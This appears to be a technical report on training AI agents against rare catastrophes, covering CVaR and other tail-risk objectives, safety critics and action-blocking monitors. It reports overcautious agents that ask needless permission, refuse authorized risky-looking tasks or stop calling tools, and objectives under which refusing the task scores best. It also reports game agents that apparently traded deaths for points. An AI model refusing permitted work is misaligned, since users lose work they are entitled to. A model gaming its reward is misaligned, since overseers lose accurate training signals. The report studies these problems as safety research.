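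The reward itself causes some needless questions. Sha and colleagues describe a system administrator who asks the agent to remove the temporary files in a named folder, and the agent asks for permission to delete that folder. They present this as correct behavior, although the user had just requested the deletion.

A habit learned from oversampled scenarios can also spread to unrelated conversations. After Reflection trained Beam on tasks in which a simulated user left out information, the model began asking unnecessary questions elsewhere. Reflection reduced this by penalizing needless questions and refusals. Rewarding helpfulness also reduced refusals in *SafeSearch* (2025), where a search agent refused more than twice as often without that reward.

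Excessive caution also affects recent commercial models. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), GPT-5.5 behaved safely on 99.5 per cent of unauthorized tasks that looked routine, but completed only 28.7 per cent of authorized tasks that looked risky. The test does not show whether the training mix caused this caution.

Oversampling can also repeat the same few scenarios. If the 10,000 hazardous rollouts come from only 20 templates, the agent sees each template 500 times, and the 3 per cent error calculated above no longer applies to hazards in general. If the standard deviation of failure rates across templates equals their mean, the error is about 22 per cent, however many rollouts the developer adds from the same templates.

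The agent may also learn the wording of a template instead of the danger it describes. *Small agents should know what their tools do* reports that a small model learned from standard refusals in public training data to avoid calling tools at all. Its accuracy on part of BFCL fell from 88.0 to 31.4 per cent, and removing those refusals from the data raised it back to 84.8 per cent.

Pairing each dangerous task with an almost identical safe one makes such shortcuts less useful. *Beyond Task Completion* (Kang, Yin et al., 2026) builds such pairs for agents that operate a desktop computer. It adds a hazard, such as a deceptive pop-up or a fake website, to an ordinary task without changing the user's request or the test for success. The agent can still finish the task safely, so refusing is the wrong response.

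Supervised training combined these tasks with ordinary tasks and outright refusals. Refusals accounted for most of the improvement in avoiding attacks, while examples of finishing the task safely preserved more of the agent's usefulness. Reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks alone then raised task success from 49.7 to 54.2 per cent and lowered the share of attacks avoided from 66.3 to 64.3 per cent. The agent therefore kept most of its ability to avoid attacks without seeing dangerous scenarios in that stage. But it still failed in about a third of attacks, so the test is weak evidence about failures that are already rare.

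## Do tail-risk and worst-case objectives solve the problem?

Chosen starts and oversampling change which rollouts the agent trains on. A developer can also change the training objective so that the agent's worst results count for more than its average. Investors use such objectives because surviving a crash can matter more to them than the average return. These objectives can weight a catastrophe sensibly, but the training program still has to estimate them from rollouts, and most batches contain no catastrophe.

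### Value at risk and CVaR

Suppose an agent carries out 100 cleanups with these results:

| Result | Reward | Cleanups |
|---|---|---|
| Finished quickly | 1 | 60 |
| Finished slowly | 0.5 | 30 |
| Failed harmlessly | 0 | 6 |
| Deleted a file that takes an hour to rebuild | −1 | 3 |
| Deleted a day's work | −10 | 1 |

The average reward is 0.62. The *value at risk* (VaR) at level α is the highest reward among the worst fraction α of cases. The fifth-worst cleanup scores 0, so the VaR at 5 per cent is 0. The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average reward over that worst fraction, which here is (−10 − 1 − 1 − 1 + 0) / 5 = −2.6. If the worst cleanup had scored −1,000, the VaR would still be 0, but the CVaR would be −200.6. At an α of 100 per cent, the CVaR is the ordinary average.

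Many papers define CVaR as the average of all rewards at or below the VaR. That works only if rewards do not tie. In the table, ten cleanups score 0 or less, so this definition would average ten cleanups instead of five. A formula by the mathematicians Rockafellar and Uryasev handles ties correctly. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, write it for rewards as

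$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \max_{\eta}\left\{\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta - R)_+\big]\right\},$$

where (*x*)<sub>+</sub> is *x* if *x* is positive and 0 otherwise. Here η is a trial threshold, and the second term subtracts the average shortfall below it, divided by α. With η at 0 and α at 5 per cent, the table gives 0 − 20 × (0.01 × 10 + 0.03 × 1) = −2.6. A threshold of −1 gives −2.8 and one of 0.5 gives −3.1, so the maximum is at the VaR.

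### Training on the worst rollouts

To train a policy on CVaR, one needs its gradient. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived it for rewards that vary continuously. Write *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*z*) for the probability density of reward *z*, and ν for the VaR. Then

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{-\infty}^{\nu} z\, f_\theta(z)\,dz.$$

Changing θ changes the density and also moves ν, so the gradient has two terms:

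$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\left[\int_{-\infty}^{\nu} z\,\nabla f_\theta(z)\,dz + \nu f_\theta(\nu)\nabla\nu\right].$$

The tail always contains a probability of exactly α. Differentiating that condition gives

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\nu}\nabla f_\theta(z)\,dz + f_\theta(\nu)\nabla\nu = 0,$$

which can replace the term with ∇ν. What remains is an integral of (*z* − ν)∇*f*<sub>θ</sub>(*z*). The same step with logarithms as in the ordinary policy gradient then gives, for whole rollouts,

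$$\nabla\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[(R-\nu)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(\tau)\,\big|\,R\le\nu\big].$$

In practice, the program samples *N* rollouts, sorts them by reward and takes the reward of number α*N* from the bottom, rounding up, as its estimate ν̂. The update is then

$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,R_i\le\hat\nu}(R_i-\hat\nu)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(\tau_i).$$

Of the 100 cleanups, the one that lost a day's work gets an advantage of −10, and the three that deleted files get −1 each. The harmless failures are exactly at the threshold, so they get 0. The program discards the 90 successes. Its updates only make bad rollouts less likely, and good ones gain probability as a side effect.

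Ordinary policy-gradient training doesn't require a particular baseline, but the gradient for conditional value at risk (CVaR) does. Its baseline must be the value at risk (VaR), the return threshold that defines the worst rollouts, to account for that threshold moving as the policy changes. Tamar and colleagues show that applying the ordinary policy gradient to the worst rollouts without this baseline can produce an arbitrarily large error. Estimating the VaR from the same rollouts also adds a bias, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of rollouts sampled.

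Discarding data makes the estimate noisier. When α is 5 per cent, the update uses only 50 rollouts from a batch of 1,000, so it takes about 20,000 rollouts to match the precision of an update that uses 1,000.

### A tail without a catastrophe

Suppose a cleanup agent has the following record, with costs instead of rewards:

| Outcome | Probability | Cost | Share of average cost | Share of CVaR at 5% |
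|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | about 70% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary failure | 30% | 1 | 97% | 83% |
| Catastrophe | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 3% | 17% |

The average cost is 0.31, of which catastrophes contribute 0.01. The worst 5 per cent of cases include all the catastrophes, and the rest are ordinary failures, so the CVaR is (0.01 + 0.04999) / 0.05, or about 1.20. Catastrophes account for about five times as large a share of the CVaR as of the average cost.

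About 99 per cent of 1,000-rollout batches contain no catastrophe. Each of these batches has about 300 ordinary failures, so the worst 50 rollouts all have a cost of exactly 1. The threshold for the worst 50 is also 1, which makes every advantage 0. The gradient is therefore zero, and the agent learns nothing from the batch, even about ordinary failures.

A training run of 200,000 rollouts has 200 such batches, and about two of them contain a catastrophe. In 13.5 per cent of runs, no batch contains one and training leaves the agent unchanged. When a catastrophe does occur, dividing by α makes its effect on the update about 20 times as large as in ordinary training. Multiplying the penalty by 20 would do the same, and neither method raises the signal-to-noise ratio, which stays at about 1.4. CVaR can therefore give catastrophes an appropriate weight, but that weight has no effect in a run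 where none occurs.

A smaller α does not help. With α at 1 in 100,000, the CVaR averages only over catastrophes, but the worst fraction of a 1,000-rollout batch is then a hundredth of a rollout. The program rounds this up to one rollout and uses the worst rollout as the threshold, which makes its advantage always 0. Getting 50 rollouts into the tail would take a batch of five million.

The tie disappears if the agent becomes good enough at ordinary work. Suppose ordinary failures fall to 3 per cent. The worst 5 per cent of cases then include some successes, the threshold is 0, and both failures and catastrophes affect training. But every costly rollout is now in the tail, so the CVaR is the average cost divided by 0.05. The catastrophe accounts for a quarter of both the average cost and the CVaR, and training on CVaR updates the policy in the same direction as ordinary training.

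If ordinary failures vary in cost, the gradient does not vanish either. Suppose their costs are spread evenly between 0 and 2. The worst 5 per cent of a typical batch are then failures with a cost above about 1.67, and the agent learns to avoid them. This reduces catastrophes only if they share a cause with those ordinary failures.

*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) relies on variation in the size of observed losses. It uses extreme-value theory to estimate the far tail from less extreme losses, much as Jones and colleagues extrapolated from their most dangerous prompts. But if every observed failure has a loss of exactly 1, the data give no indication that a loss of 1,000 is possible.

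Another option is to maximize average reward while keeping the CVaR within a limit, as in *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (2014). The agent then keeps learning from its successes, but the program still has to estimate the CVaR. Suppose the limit on the CVaR of cost is 1.1 and the agent's true value is 1.20, which violates it. The estimate is 1.0, within the limit, in 99 per cent of batches and about 21 in the rest.

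### Blindness to success

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) found that such ties can also prevent an agent from learning a good strategy it has already tried. In the paper's Guarded Maze, an agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses one point per step, up to 32. A short path crosses a zone where, in 20 per cent of episodes, a guard imposes a random penalty averaging 32 points. The short path has the best average score, but a longer path has the best CVaR at 5 per cent.

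Standard CVaR training used only the worst 20 of every 400 episodes. In most batches these all scored −32, because the agent had wandered without reaching either the guard or the target. The agent sometimes took the long path, which was the right strategy, in up to half of its episodes, but these episodes were never among the worst 20, so training never reinforced it. The researchers call this *blindness to success*.

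They proved that the agent is unlikely to escape by luck. If the worst fraction β of its episodes tie, and β is larger than α, the chance of escaping within *n* updates is at most

$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}.$$

If the worst 25 per cent of episodes are tied, α is 5 per cent and each batch has 400 episodes, the chance of escape is below one in ten million even after a million updates. Larger batches make escape less likely because the share of tied episodes varies less from batch to batch.

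Their remedy, CeSoR, has two parts. One is a *soft* risk level, which starts at 100 per cent, so that the agent first learns from all its episodes. It then falls steadily and reaches the intended α after 80 per cent of the training. The other part makes bad conditions more common, using a version of the cross-entropy method that Xu and colleagues tried on simulated crashes:

1. The program draws 20 per cent of the episodes under natural conditions and the rest under adjusted ones.
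2. It uses the natural episodes to estimate the threshold for the worst fraction α.
3. It finds the conditions under which the agent scored worst, using a less strict threshold if too few episodes fall below the one from step 2.
4. It shifts the adjusted conditions towards those, with importance weights to correct for the earlier adjustments.

In the maze, the program could change how often the guard appeared and how much it charged. The agent learned the long path only when training combined these adjusted conditions with the soft risk level. With the soft risk level alone, it learned the short path, because guards appeared too rarely to outweigh that path's better average, and with the adjusted conditions alone, it still overlooked the long path.

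The researchers also tested CeSoR on two other tasks:

| Task | Ordinary training | Standard CVaR training | CeSoR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following an erratic driver, α = 1% | Rare collisions | Stayed too far behind | No collisions in the tests |
| Allocating servers | 4 by default, slow at peak times | 8 at all times | 5 by default, more at peak times |

In the driving task, CeSoR reduced the CVaR cost by 28 per cent, while standard CVaR training did worse than ordinary training even when measured by CVaR. The researchers also proved that sampling directly from the worst fraction α would reduce the gradient's variance to at most α times its previous value, enough to make up for the discarded data. The adjusted conditions achieve only part of this reduction.

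The hazards in these tests were fairly common. The other driver had a 0.2 per cent chance of braking hard at each of 20 decisions, so about 4 per cent of episodes contained an emergency stop. Like OFFER, CeSoR needs examples of bad results before it can identify the conditions that cause them. The maze agent trained on 100,000 episodes. At the cleanup agent's catastrophe rate, that many episodes would contain only about one catastrophe.

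If a developer already knows about a hazard, oversampling it fixes the empty tail. In the earlier example with 10 per cent faulty machines, a batch of 1,000 rollouts contains about ten catastrophes, so the CVaR gradient almost never vanishes. But ordinary training would use the same ten catastrophes and the other 990 rollouts too.

CVaR training can make catastrophes more common. In *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026), agents defended a simulated computer network, and an episode counted as catastrophic if alerts passed a set threshold. After CVaR training, 9 per cent of episodes were catastrophic, compared with 1.5 and 1 per cent for two versions of ordinary training. An agent trained with a limit on operating costs had no catastrophic episodes, but its return over the worst 10 per cent of episodes averaged −9,694, compared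 with −6,509 for the CVaR-trained agent. A better CVaR does not guarantee fewer catastrophes, because CVaR also depends on how bad the other episodes in the tail are.

### Risk-averse language models

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) made an early attempt to train language models this way in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*. They trained GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J to finish movie reviews in a positive tone, and GPT-2 to continue toxic comments without toxicity. Their method starts by training on full batches, then gradually restricts each update to the lowest-scoring texts, such as the worst 40 or 20 per cent.

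The researchers tested the models on the most negative or toxic prompts. On the reviews, GPT-2 averaged −0.44 on a sentiment scale after risk-averse training and −1.16 after ordinary reinforcement learning. The difference is uncertain because each method had only three training runs, and the standard deviations were 0.51 and 0.37. Risk-averse training also gave better scores on both toxicity tests. They report that it also raised the average score over all prompts, but the model became slightly worse at predicting ordinary positive reviews.

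The tail in these experiments was mostly difficult prompts, which appear in every batch. Liu and colleagues instead looked at the worst of many answers to the same prompt. They trained a single model that takes the risk level α as an input, so users can make it more or less cautious without retraining. A small second network learns the threshold η in the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula for each prompt and risk level.

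They trained this adjustable model at risk levels from 10 to 90 per cent and tested it at levels in between. For comparison, they used Chaudhary and colleagues' method to train separate models at fixed risk levels. Higher scores in the table are better, and the three tasks use different scales. The worst 80 per cent is the closest available measure to the average.

| Task and model | Answers averaged | Fixed at 90% | Fixed at 10% | Adjustable |
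|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harmful answers, Llama 3.1 8B | Worst 20% | 5.68 | 8.59 | 8.68 |
| | Worst 80% | 8.86 | 9.25 | 9.44 |
| Positive reviews, Pythia 2.8B | Worst 20% | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| | Worst 80% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Avoiding toxicity, Pythia 2.8B | Worst 20% | −0.287 | −0.100 | −0.102 |
| | Worst 80% | −0.089 | −0.081 | −0.075 |

Training on the worst 10 per cent greatly improved the worst answers. It lowered the near-average score only on the reviews, where the results varied widely between runs. The adjustable model matched the better of the two fixed models almost everywhere, but it used a different setting for each row.

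These results do not show that the method can suppress rare failures. The researchers sampled 32 answers per prompt in training and 64 in testing, so the worst 20 per cent for each test prompt was about 13 answers. An answer with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would appear about once in 1,600 test prompts.

The models in those two studies did not use tools. *Web Agent Agentic Reinforcement Learning Decision Model Under Multi-Cost and Failure Risk* (Ma, Yue and colleagues, 2026) added a CVaR term when training a web agent. The failure rate fell from 18.2 to 12.5 per cent, but the paper also raised the penalty for failure, so CVaR may not explain the improvement. The failures, such as rejected forms and blocked requests, were neither rare nor catastrophic. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used a related tail measure with language-model agents, but only to block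 risky actions while the agent runs. None of these studies used a tail objective to train a language-model agent whose tools can do irreversible damage.

### Exponential utility and the worst case

CVaR ignores everything outside the tail. *Exponential utility* instead counts every rollout but gives expensive ones much more weight. For a cost *X*, the agent minimizes

$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\kappa X}\big].$$

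This is close to the average cost when κ is near 0, and it approaches the highest possible cost as κ grows. A *worst-case* objective depends only on that highest cost, however unlikely it is.

To compare how cautious these objectives are, suppose the cleanup agent can refuse a task at a cost of 1, the same as an ordinary failure. If it attempts the task, it still has a 30 per cent chance of an ordinary failure. The table shows how rare a catastrophe has to be before attempting the task is better than refusing:

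| Objective | Attempt the task if a catastrophe is rarer than |
|---|---|
| Average cost | 1 in 1,400 |
| Exponential utility, κ = 0.001 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Exponential utility, κ = 0.01 | 1 in 3 million |
| Exponential utility, κ = 0.1 | 1 in 4 × 10<sup>44</sup> |
| CVaR at 5% | Never better |
| Worst case | Never better |

Refusing the task scores better under CVaR here because ordinary failures already fill the worst 5 per cent of outcomes, so successes don't affect the score. If ordinary failures fell to 3 per cent, attempting the task would score better whenever a catastrophe was rarer than about 1 in 50,000.

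Exponential utility is very sensitive to κ. A catastrophe with probability *p* begins to dominate the objective once κ times its cost exceeds log(1/*p*), which is about 11.5 when *p* is 1 in 100,000. For a cost of 1,000, the threshold is a κ of about 0.0115. Well above the threshold, the catastrophe's probability has little effect on the objective. At a κ of 0.1, making the catastrophe a thousand times rarer reduces the objective only from about 885 to 816.

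A developer who uses exponential utility assumes that the worst harm can be given a meaningful number and that very large costs are sufficiently rare. The Guarded Maze violates the second assumption because the guard's payment follows an exponential distribution, which has no upper limit. For any κ of 1/32 or more, the short path's expected exponential cost is infinite.

The gradient of exponential utility does not vanish when failures are tied. With κ at 0.01, a batch without a catastrophe produces nearly the same update as ordinary training. But if one of 1,000 rollouts is catastrophic, that rollout gets about 96 per cent of the total weight, so the update depends almost entirely on it.

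Taken literally, a worst-case objective gives a language model nothing to learn from. A softmax policy assigns every command some probability, so every policy has the same worst outcome, and training cannot improve it. A more useful version considers the worst *environment* and averages over the agent's own choices:

$$\max_\pi\,\min_{c\in U}\,\mathbb{E}[R\mid\pi,c].$$

Here *U* is the set of environments the developer wants the agent to handle. If *U* includes a computer on which every command erases the disk, refusing every task may be the best policy. Christiano's rule that only plausible observations count would exclude such a computer. If *U* is too narrow, training leaves out real dangers.

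CVaR limits this pessimism. Greenberg and colleagues note that maximizing CVaR is equivalent to maximizing the average in a robust setting. In that setting, an imagined opponent makes bad outcomes more likely but cannot multiply any probability by more than 1/α. At an α of 5 per cent, the opponent can raise the catastrophe's probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 5,000 and turn every other rollout into an ordinary failure. The average cost is then 0.2 from catastrophes plus 0.9998 from ordinary failures, or about 1.20, the same as the CVaR calculated above.

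A worst-case objective doesn't require probabilities for the environments, which helps when developers know the hazards but not how common they are. If the set of environments *U* contains ordinary machines, machines with a misconfigured temporary directory and machines with a shared drive inside the project folder, training concentrates on whichever type the agent currently handles worst. The agent still has to make the mistake often enough on those machines for the program to measure it.

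## Can a learned model of danger warn the agent before the catastrophe?

The objectives in the previous section all score a rollout by how it ends. But an agent that wipes a home directory has often done something risky several steps earlier, and a penalty at the end does not show which step that was. A *safety critic* is a learned model that takes a situation and a proposed action and estimates the probability that a catastrophe will follow. Training can use this estimate to penalize the risky step, even in rollouts that end well, or a program can use it to block the step before the agent takes it.

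Write *c*(*s*) = 1 if state *s* is a catastrophe and 0 if it is not. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, define the critic's value by a recursive equation:

$$Q(s,a) = c(s) + \big(1-c(s)\big)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big].$$

Here *s*′ is the next state, *a*′ is the action the agent takes there, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. If the catastrophe has already happened, the value is 1. Otherwise it is the average value one step later, discounted by γ. With γ at 1, *Q* is the probability of a catastrophe at any later point. Training reduces the squared difference between the critic's estimate for each recorded step and the right-hand side of the equation.

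Suppose the cleanup agent has to set a variable to the location of a temporary directory, and in one rollout in 10,000 it mistakenly sets the variable to the home directory. It then skips checking the variable one time in five. If it checks, it notices and corrects the mistake. If it skips the check, half the time it runs a recursive delete on that location, and otherwise it deletes folders by name, which is safe.

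| Action | *Q* with γ = 1 | *Q* with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the variable to the home directory | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Skips the check | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| Runs the recursive delete | 1 | 0.9 |

The discount limits how early the warning can come. If the agent does 50 steps of other work between setting the variable and cleaning up, a discount of 0.9 reduces the first value to about 0.0004, while a discount of 0.99 leaves it at 0.06.

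With γ at 1, the danger rises by 0.1 when the agent sets the variable, by 0.4 when it skips the check and by 0.5 when it deletes. Training can split a penalty of *C* among the three commands in those proportions, whereas GRPO would penalize every command in the rollout equally. Checking the variable lowers the danger by 0.1, so the check receives credit.

Training also gets more examples. In 200,000 rollouts, the agent sets the variable wrongly about 20 times but deletes the home directory only about twice. A penalty of 0.1*C* applied 20 times has the same average effect on training as a penalty of *C* applied twice, but the signal-to-noise ratio is √20, or about 4.5, instead of √2, or about 1.4.

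This works only if the critic already has the right value of 0.1, and ordinary training gives it very little data from which to learn that value. The 20 wrong settings lead to about four skipped checks and two deletions. Two deletions in four skipped checks is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 7 to 93 per cent. In 13.5 per cent of training runs there are no deletions, and the critic learns that nothing is dangerous.

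However, a critic can learn from constructed catastrophes. What happens after a recursive delete does not depend on how often the agent runs one, so the example needs no importance weight for that action. Restarting the agent 1,000 times from just after the wrong setting would add about 100 deletions to the training data.

### Fear of past disasters

The best-known early methods come from games and robot control, where failures are much more common than one in 100,000. Lipton and colleagues proposed *intrinsic fear* because their game-playing agents kept forgetting how to avoid catastrophes. After each catastrophe, the program stores the states just before it, for example the last five, in a danger list, and the earlier states of that episode in a safe list. The number of states added to the danger list each time is called the *fear radius*. A second network, *F*, learns to tell the two lists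 apart. It always trains on equal numbers from each, so danger states remain half of its training data however rare catastrophes become.

The agent learns the value of each action from a target that includes a penalty for approaching danger:

$$y = r + \max_{a'} Q_{\text{task}}(s',a') - \lambda F(s').$$

*Q*<sub>task</sub> is the expected task reward, and λ sets the strength of the fear.

In one test, a player on a hill earned more reward the higher it stood, but fell off if it went past the top. With a fear radius of 5 and a λ of 40, the agents stopped falling within 14 episodes. In Cart-Pole, a short radius failed in some runs because the fear model warned only in the last five moves, when the pole could no longer be saved, so Lipton and colleagues widened the radius to 20. Replaying past catastrophes more often, without a fear model, did not help.

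Fear raised the score in all three Atari games tested and reduced deaths in *Asteroids*, but in *Seaquest* the agents died about as often as before. The researchers suspect that the agents had found a way to trade deaths for points.

Because the two lists have equal weight, the fear score overstates the probability of danger when dangerous states are rare. If only one state in 1,000 is dangerous, a score of 0.5 means a 1 in 1,000 chance that the state is dangerous, and a score of 0.9 means a chance of about 1 in 110.

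The penalty can also change which policy is best. Lipton and colleagues proved that, with an accurate fear model and rewards between 0 and 1, the loss in average reward is at most λε, where ε is how often the best policy visits the danger zone. In a game where good players stay away from the edge, ε is tiny. But for the cleanup agent, ε is close to 1 because every cleanup with `rm -rf` is a few characters away from disaster, so the bound doesn't rule out losing the whole task reward.

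For example, suppose a correct cleanup earns a reward of 1 and takes five steps, each with a fear score of 0.3. With λ at 1, the fear penalties add up to 1.5, so the best policy is to refuse the task. A program can avoid this by subtracting reward when the score rises and adding it back when the score falls. These adjustments cancel over a rollout that starts and ends safely, while a rollout that ends in catastrophe loses λ in total, the same as with an ordinary penalty.

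### Blocking dangerous actions

Srinivasan and colleagues use the critic to restrict the agent's choices. Their method, SQRL, first trains the agent and the critic in a setting where failures do little harm, such as a simulator. The agent then learns a harder task, and the program removes every action whose estimated danger exceeds a threshold:

$$\bar\pi(a\mid s) \propto \begin{cases}\pi(a\mid s) & \text{if } Q(s,a)\le\epsilon,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

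If the sampled actions all exceed the threshold, the agent takes the least dangerous one.

With a threshold of 0.2, the cleanup agent could still set the variable but could not skip the check. It would always catch its mistake, so the true danger of setting the variable would fall from 0.1 to 0. The critic should therefore learn from recent rollouts of the restricted agent. If it also used data from an early version that always skipped the check, it would estimate the danger of setting the variable at 0.5.

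SQRL was tested on three simulated tasks:

- An agent crossing a narrow bridge between lava pits fell in 1 per cent of attempts while learning. With a threshold of 0.05 it took the long way round, and with 0.2 it crossed the bridge.
- A four-legged robot learning to run faster fell about 5 per cent of the time, compared with about three times as often without a critic.
- A robot hand turning a cube dropped it less often than with any other method, but did the task less well than it did without a critic.

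The method has a safety guarantee, but its assumptions exclude most of the cases this report covers. The guarantee requires the critic to be exact and its earlier training to cover every state and action the agent meets later. Srinivasan and colleagues also assume that any action that can lead directly to failure does so with a probability above the threshold, which excludes actions that only occasionally cause failure.

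### Overestimating the danger on purpose

Choosing actions with a critic also tends to favor actions whose risk the critic underestimates. Suppose an agent can choose among 100 commands that each carry a true risk of 10 per cent, and the critic's estimates are typically off by 4 percentage points. The lowest estimate will be about zero, so the agent picks a command that looks safe but is as risky as the others. Training a policy against the critic has a similar effect. The errors are likely to be largest for unfamiliar actions, where the critic has the least data.

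Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, respond by making the critic pessimistic. They add a term to its training that raises the estimated danger of actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions in the recorded data. If the critic had a separate value for every state and action, the result would be

$$Q(s,a) = \text{target} + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{d(a\mid s)} - 1\right),$$

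where *d* is the action's share of the data in that state and α sets the strength of the pessimism. With α at 0.05, an action that the policy chooses 20 per cent of the time but that makes up only 5 per cent of the data gets an extra 0.15.

This corrects for a mismatch between the policy and the data, but not for rarity. If the agent types the stray `~/` once in a million times and the data contains it equally often, the ratio is 1 and the critic adds nothing.

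During training, the program samples up to 100 actions and uses the lowest-rated one. The researchers also limit how much each update can change the policy, and prove that with high probability the new policy's chance of failure is at most

$$L + n + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\gamma\,m\sqrt{2\delta}}{1-\gamma} - b\right).$$

Here *L* is the failure rate the designer allows, *n* is sampling error, *b* is the critic's average overestimate, δ limits the change in policy, and *m* is the largest average change in danger that the new policy causes in any state. With γ at 0.99 and both δ and *m* at 0.01, the change in policy adds 14 to the bound. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound is then informative only if *b* is at least 0.13. The bound is far from guaranteeing a failure rate of one in a million.

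In simulations of five robot tasks, the method reduced failures during training by up to half compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or better task performance. But stricter limits on failures slowed task learning. Even with an allowed failure rate of zero, the agents failed quite often early in training, while the critic was still inaccurate. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that learns only from its own failures has to fail a few times.

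### Handing control to a second policy

Blocking an action does not help an agent that is already in danger. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) therefore trains two policies, one to do the task and one only to reduce the danger. When the critic rates the danger of the task policy's proposed action above a threshold, the other policy acts instead.

The critic and the recovery policy are first trained on recorded failures, which the researchers produced deliberately, for instance by steering the agent into the nearest obstacle. In a task where a robot arm had to lift one block without toppling others, they used 20,000 recorded steps, but 1,000 worked nearly as well. Performance was much worse without this initial training.

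Across six simulated tasks, the ratio of successes to failures was 2 to 20 times as high as with the next-best method, and on a real surgical robot avoiding obstacles it was three times as high. In most tasks, the recovery policy had already taken over when a failure occurred, so the method had detected the danger but failed to avoid it. In the block tasks, a recovery policy that relied on the critic alone did poorly, probably because of errors in the critic. One that also predicted the effects of its actions did much better.

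When the recovery policy replaces an action the task policy proposed, the program trains the task policy as if its own proposal had produced the result. Without this relabeling, the agent rarely completed its task. But relabeling can also keep the task policy from learning that an action is dangerous. If the cleanup agent proposes a catastrophic delete and the recovery policy lists the directory instead, the training data shows the delete as harmless. The agent might keep proposing such deletes, and would then be unsafe on any computer without the critic.

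### Danger models for language-model agents

A language model's training text describes catastrophes, so a critic built on the model has some knowledge of danger before any catastrophe occurs. But Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, found that models often call `sudo rm -rf /*` dangerous when asked, yet miss the danger in a record of an agent's actions or run such commands themselves. The critic therefore needs further training to give useful warnings.

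Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, trained a small network on records of agents' actions. A step that comes *d* steps before the first hazardous action gets the label

$$e^{-(d-1)/\rho},$$

up to a maximum distance, and steps in safe records get 0. This is close to the discounted critic, with γ equal to *e*<sup>−1/ρ</sup>, except that the labels reflect what the recorded agents did next and not what the current agent would do.

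On new examples from the benchmark that supplied its training data, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3 per cent of unsafe cases, on average 3.6 steps ahead, and raised false alarms in 3.7 per cent of safe cases. On a benchmark of security problems it had not trained on, it intervened early only 34.8 per cent of the time, and on another its false-alarm rate was 29.4 per cent.

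Even the lower false-alarm rate is a problem when catastrophes are rare. If 1 in 100,000 tasks involved a catastrophe, then over ten million tasks DreamGuard at its best would catch about 96 of the 100 catastrophes and raise about 370,000 false alarms.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, come closest to the robotics methods. They used reinforcement learning to train a 1-billion-parameter language model as both critic and recovery policy. Their critic learns from a *margin*, ℓ, that measures how far the agent is from failure, such as the money left in a shopping budget:

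$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s') + \gamma\min\Big\{\ell(s'),\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big\}.$$

The minimum records how close the agent comes to failure, and the maximum reflects the assumption that the agent does its best to recover. Near misses therefore provide a signal even if no failure occurs. Deleting a home directory has no obvious margin, so a developer would have to invent one.

In a simple driving simulation described in text, this model reached the goal safely in 77.3 per cent of attempts and failed in 18.8 per cent. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, given the same role without training, succeeded in 39.5 per cent. But the trained critic was overconfident about recovery, rating as safe 44 per cent of the actions that led to a failure the recovery policy could not prevent. Pandya and colleagues also tested a monitor that judged only whether the next action would cause a failure. Pairing it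 with a recovery policy hardly helped, because its warnings came too late.

*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) puts the danger model on the server that gives an agent its tools. Before each tool call, this 8-billion-parameter model predicts the resulting state and labels it safe, critical or unsafe. It blocks calls that would lead to unsafe states. In a critical state, one wrong call could cause a catastrophe, so the model removes the tools that could cause one and lets the agent continue with the rest.

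The model first learns to predict the effects of tool calls, then studies 2,000 worked examples, and finally trains by reinforcement learning. It earns one reward for the correct label and another for removing the right tools. An all-or-nothing reward for the tools would treat one missed tool as a complete failure, so Wang and colleagues combine the number of dangerous tools missed, *F*<sub>1</sub>, and of safe tools removed, *F*<sub>2</sub>, into a smooth error:

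$$g = \mu\ln\left(e^{\alpha_1F_1/\mu} + e^{\alpha_2F_2/\mu}\right).$$

(This leaves out constants for the ideal error counts.) The weights α set how much each kind of mistake counts, and μ controls the smoothness. With both weights and μ set to 1, *g* is 0.69 for a perfect answer, 1.31 for one missed tool and 3.05 for three. Another formula gives higher rewards for lower errors. On the benchmark AgentHarm, replacing this reward with the all-or-nothing version left the score on harmful tasks at 0.19 but cut the score on harmless tasks from 0.69 to 0.59.

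The smooth reward makes the danger model's training signal less sparse but does not supply examples of catastrophes. The researchers created those examples by altering safe records at key moments so that the agent took a dangerous action.

On 144 tasks with ToolEmu's simulated tools, SafeMCP raised GPT-4o's safety score from 0.42 to 0.99 and lowered its usefulness from 0.25 to 0.22. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, safety rose from 0.63 to 0.94, but usefulness fell from 0.54 to 0.42. The training data used tools from ToolEmu and AgentHarm, so these results may overstate how well the method works with unfamiliar tools.

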